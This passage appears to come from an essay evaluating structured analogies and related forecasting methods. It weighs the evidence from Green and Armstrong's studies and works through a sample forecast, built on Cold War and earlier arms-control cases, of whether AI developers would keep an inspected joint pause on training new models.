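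Thinking about similar cases in the abstract didn't make students' forecasts more accurate. Green and Armstrong asked some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and say how many would end in each way. These students were right 33 per cent of the time, the same as students who just picked an outcome. So the benefit of structured analogies, if it is real, probably comes from recalling actual cases and how they ended.

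The success of role-play suggests that analogies may not be the best tool for predicting a negotiation. When Green used the most common role-play result in each conflict as a combined forecast, it was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had typically expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40 per cent. But the game theorists apparently didn't build formal models, so the study tested their expertise more than game theory itself.

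Armstrong and Green report that forecasters who only imagined themselves in each role were no more accurate than those who used unaided judgement. To forecast talks between AI developers, one could instead have people act out the roles of chief executives, investors and officials and see what they agree on. This might work well for one decision that the parties are about to make, but it would be much harder to reproduce two years of new models and changing governments in an afternoon session.

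### How strong the evidence is

Eight conflicts is a very small sample, as Green acknowledges. Only one was between governments, and none concerned a joint limit on a technology. He also compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over. Someone forecasting a live dispute might have left out the option that the parties eventually chose. Five people later compared the options with what had happened, and for three of the eight conflicts, most of them thought that no option fully matched the actual decision.

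The number of forecasts is also small. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that experts working alone made 60 forecasts with structured analogies and 96 without. If these forecasts were independent, the gain from 32 to 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The real margin is probably wider, because many of the forecasts concerned the same few conflicts.

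The 60 per cent figure comes from an even smaller group, and we can't tell how much the method contributed to it, because experts who can name two analogies and have direct experience of the closest one may have faced an easier question. Few people have direct experience of a verified limit on a dangerous technology, so forecasters of AI should probably expect something closer to 46 per cent, and perhaps less.

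Green and Armstrong have a professional interest in structured analogies because they devised the method, tested it and have promoted it since, though they say they have no commercial interest in any forecasting method. In 2017 they wrote that structured analogies had been 41 per cent more accurate than unaided judgement in the eight conflicts. The overall results don't support that figure. Forecasts were correct 32 per cent of the time with unaided judgement and 46 per cent with structured analogies, so the share of wrong forecasts fell from 68 to 54 per cent, a reduction of about 21 per cent. The reduction was 41 per cent only for the best-placed experts, who were wrong 40 per cent of the time.

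Their 2017 review found two later studies by other researchers. In one, people predicted the box-office revenue of 19 films by rating how similar they were to earlier films, and their errors were less than half as large as those of statistical models. This is encouraging for the method, but forecasters have thousands of past films to compare and very few arms control agreements.

The other study found a much smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to predict the take-up of two government programmes, a subsidy for students' laptops and internet safety training for parents. Twenty experts used unaided judgement. Another 20 listed and rated analogies, then made their own forecasts instead of leaving that to an administrator. Using analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent. The experts recalled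 only about one analogy on average, and those who recalled two or three seemed to do better.

A group of five experts who discussed their analogies over dinner improved on unaided judgement by 54.4 per cent, whereas collaboration hadn't helped in the eight conflicts. One group's result can't settle the disagreement, but pooling analogies is an easy way to look beyond the single case that each person remembers. It would be sensible to collect ratings privately before any discussion, so that the most confident person doesn't set them for everyone.

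### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants to predict whether, by 31 December 2028, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will have kept a joint limit on training new models for six months in a row, with outside inspectors confirming it. The limit would have to begin by the end of June 2028, which leaves about 18 months to agree on it.

Six cases seem relevant:

- The Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected.
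- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their battleships. It lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had decided to leave.
- The pause in nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.
- SALT I, the 1972 agreements in which the two superpowers limited missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each checked on the other by satellite.
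- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme.
- The pause in some recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, they did so until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975.

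The forecaster now rates how closely each case resembles the AI developers' situation, using only features that plausibly explain why a limit held or failed. This example uses three features, each rated from 0 to 3: how much a party would lose to its rivals by holding back alone, how hard it was to check compliance, and whether an authority above the parties could have enforced the limit. The ratings are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

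| Case | Loss from holding back alone | Difficulty of checking | Authority above the parties | Total | Kept for six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Nuclear test pause | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| SALT I | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

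These ratings measure similarity, not how favourable each case was to restraint. The Washington treaty gets 0 for checking because battleships are easy to see, unlike training runs. The Biological Weapons Convention gets 3 because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, much as the same chips can serve customers or train a model. It gets only 1 for the loss from holding back because the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, when it doubted their military value. The biologists get 3 for authority because governments and universities funded their work and could have stopped it, as the American government could stop the three companies.

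The ratings add up to 22, and the cases in which the parties kept the limit account for 14 of that, so the weighted forecast is 14/22, or 64 per cent. Green and Armstrong tested a different rule. Under theirs, the forecaster would use only the recombinant DNA pause, which has the highest rating, and predict that the developers will keep a limit. A weighted average uses all the cases and produces a probability, but nobody has shown that it is more accurate for questions like this one.

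### Changing one case

The recombinant DNA pause contributes more than a quarter of the total weight, and a critic could argue that it doesn't belong on the list. The biologists were competing for discoveries and prizes, not for tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and no company had yet made money from the technique. If the forecaster drops the case, the forecast falls to 8/16, or 50 per cent.

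In SALT I, the two governments kept the limits for six months, but only after negotiating for two and a half years. The AI developers have only 18 months to agree, and SALT I would have failed on that timetable. If we keep all six cases but count SALT I as a "no", the forecast is 11/22, or 50 per cent again. With both changes it is 5/16, or 31 per cent. These differences come from judging two events of half a century ago differently, without any new evidence about AI.

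The choice of cases affects the forecast as much as the ratings do. People remember treaties better than failed proposals, such as the attempts to limit the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Adding that failure, rated the same as the Washington treaty, would lower the original forecast from 64 to 58 per cent. Adding a longer list of failed proposals would lower it much further.

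A still larger problem is that the parties in five of the six cases had already accepted some limit, whereas the AI developers haven't. The cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether parties keep a limit, but very little about whether they will agree to one. It is better to estimate separately the chance that the developers will agree to a limit and the chance that they will then keep it, and multiply the two, a technique that Armstrong and Green call multiplicative decomposition.

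Without the Baruch Plan, the ratings add up to 18, so the chance that the developers would keep a limit once they had accepted it is 14/18, or 78 per cent. The direct evidence is more useful for estimating the chance that they will accept one in time. The White House accord doesn't limit speed, no rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay, and Amodei thinks companies may need the government's help to get around competition law. If the forecaster puts the chance of acceptance at 10 per cent, the overall forecast is 0.10 × 0.78, or about 8 per cent. If the forecaster puts it at 30 per cent, the overall forecast is about 23 per cent.

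The estimate of 8 per cent is more believable than the estimate of 64 per cent because it doesn't assume that the hardest step has already happened. The 10 per cent is still a guess, but it concerns something forecasters can investigate by asking whether the companies are negotiating, who would inspect their data centres and whether competition authorities would object.

### When to set the analogies aside

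If a case lacks the cause that would have to operate among AI developers, it fails the philosophers' criteria and should get no weight in a weighted average of analogies. Even with low weights, several irrelevant cases can together outweigh one good one. The forecaster should also discard the result if a reasonable change to one case would change the decision that depends on it. For example, if an investor would act at 60 per cent but not at 50, they should not rely on a forecast that falls from 64 to 50 when one case is dropped.

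The analogies also become less useful as better evidence arrives. If the three companies signed a limit in 2027 and let inspectors in, the probability of an agreement would rise from 10 to 100 per cent, and the forecast would immediately rise to 78 per cent. If inspectors then found that one company was secretly training a large model, the limit would have failed, regardless of what happened in 1922 or 1972. If they instead reported full compliance for five months, the Biological Weapons Convention would be a poor reason to keep the forecast at 78 per cent.

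The cases can still help forecasters decide what to watch for. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961, it quickly carried out a long series that it had clearly prepared during the pause. Inspectors of an AI limit should therefore look for preparations as well as violations. For example, a company might assemble the data, chips and staff for a much larger training run than it is allowed to start.

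The test pause also shows why it matters who is left out. France had not joined it and exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, while the other three powers were still refraining from tests. Su and Jia warn that comparing today's competition with the Cold War hides the influence of everyone except the two main rivals. A limit among three American companies would leave out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, so a forecaster should ask how much progress by those developers within six months would make one of the three decide it could no longer wait.
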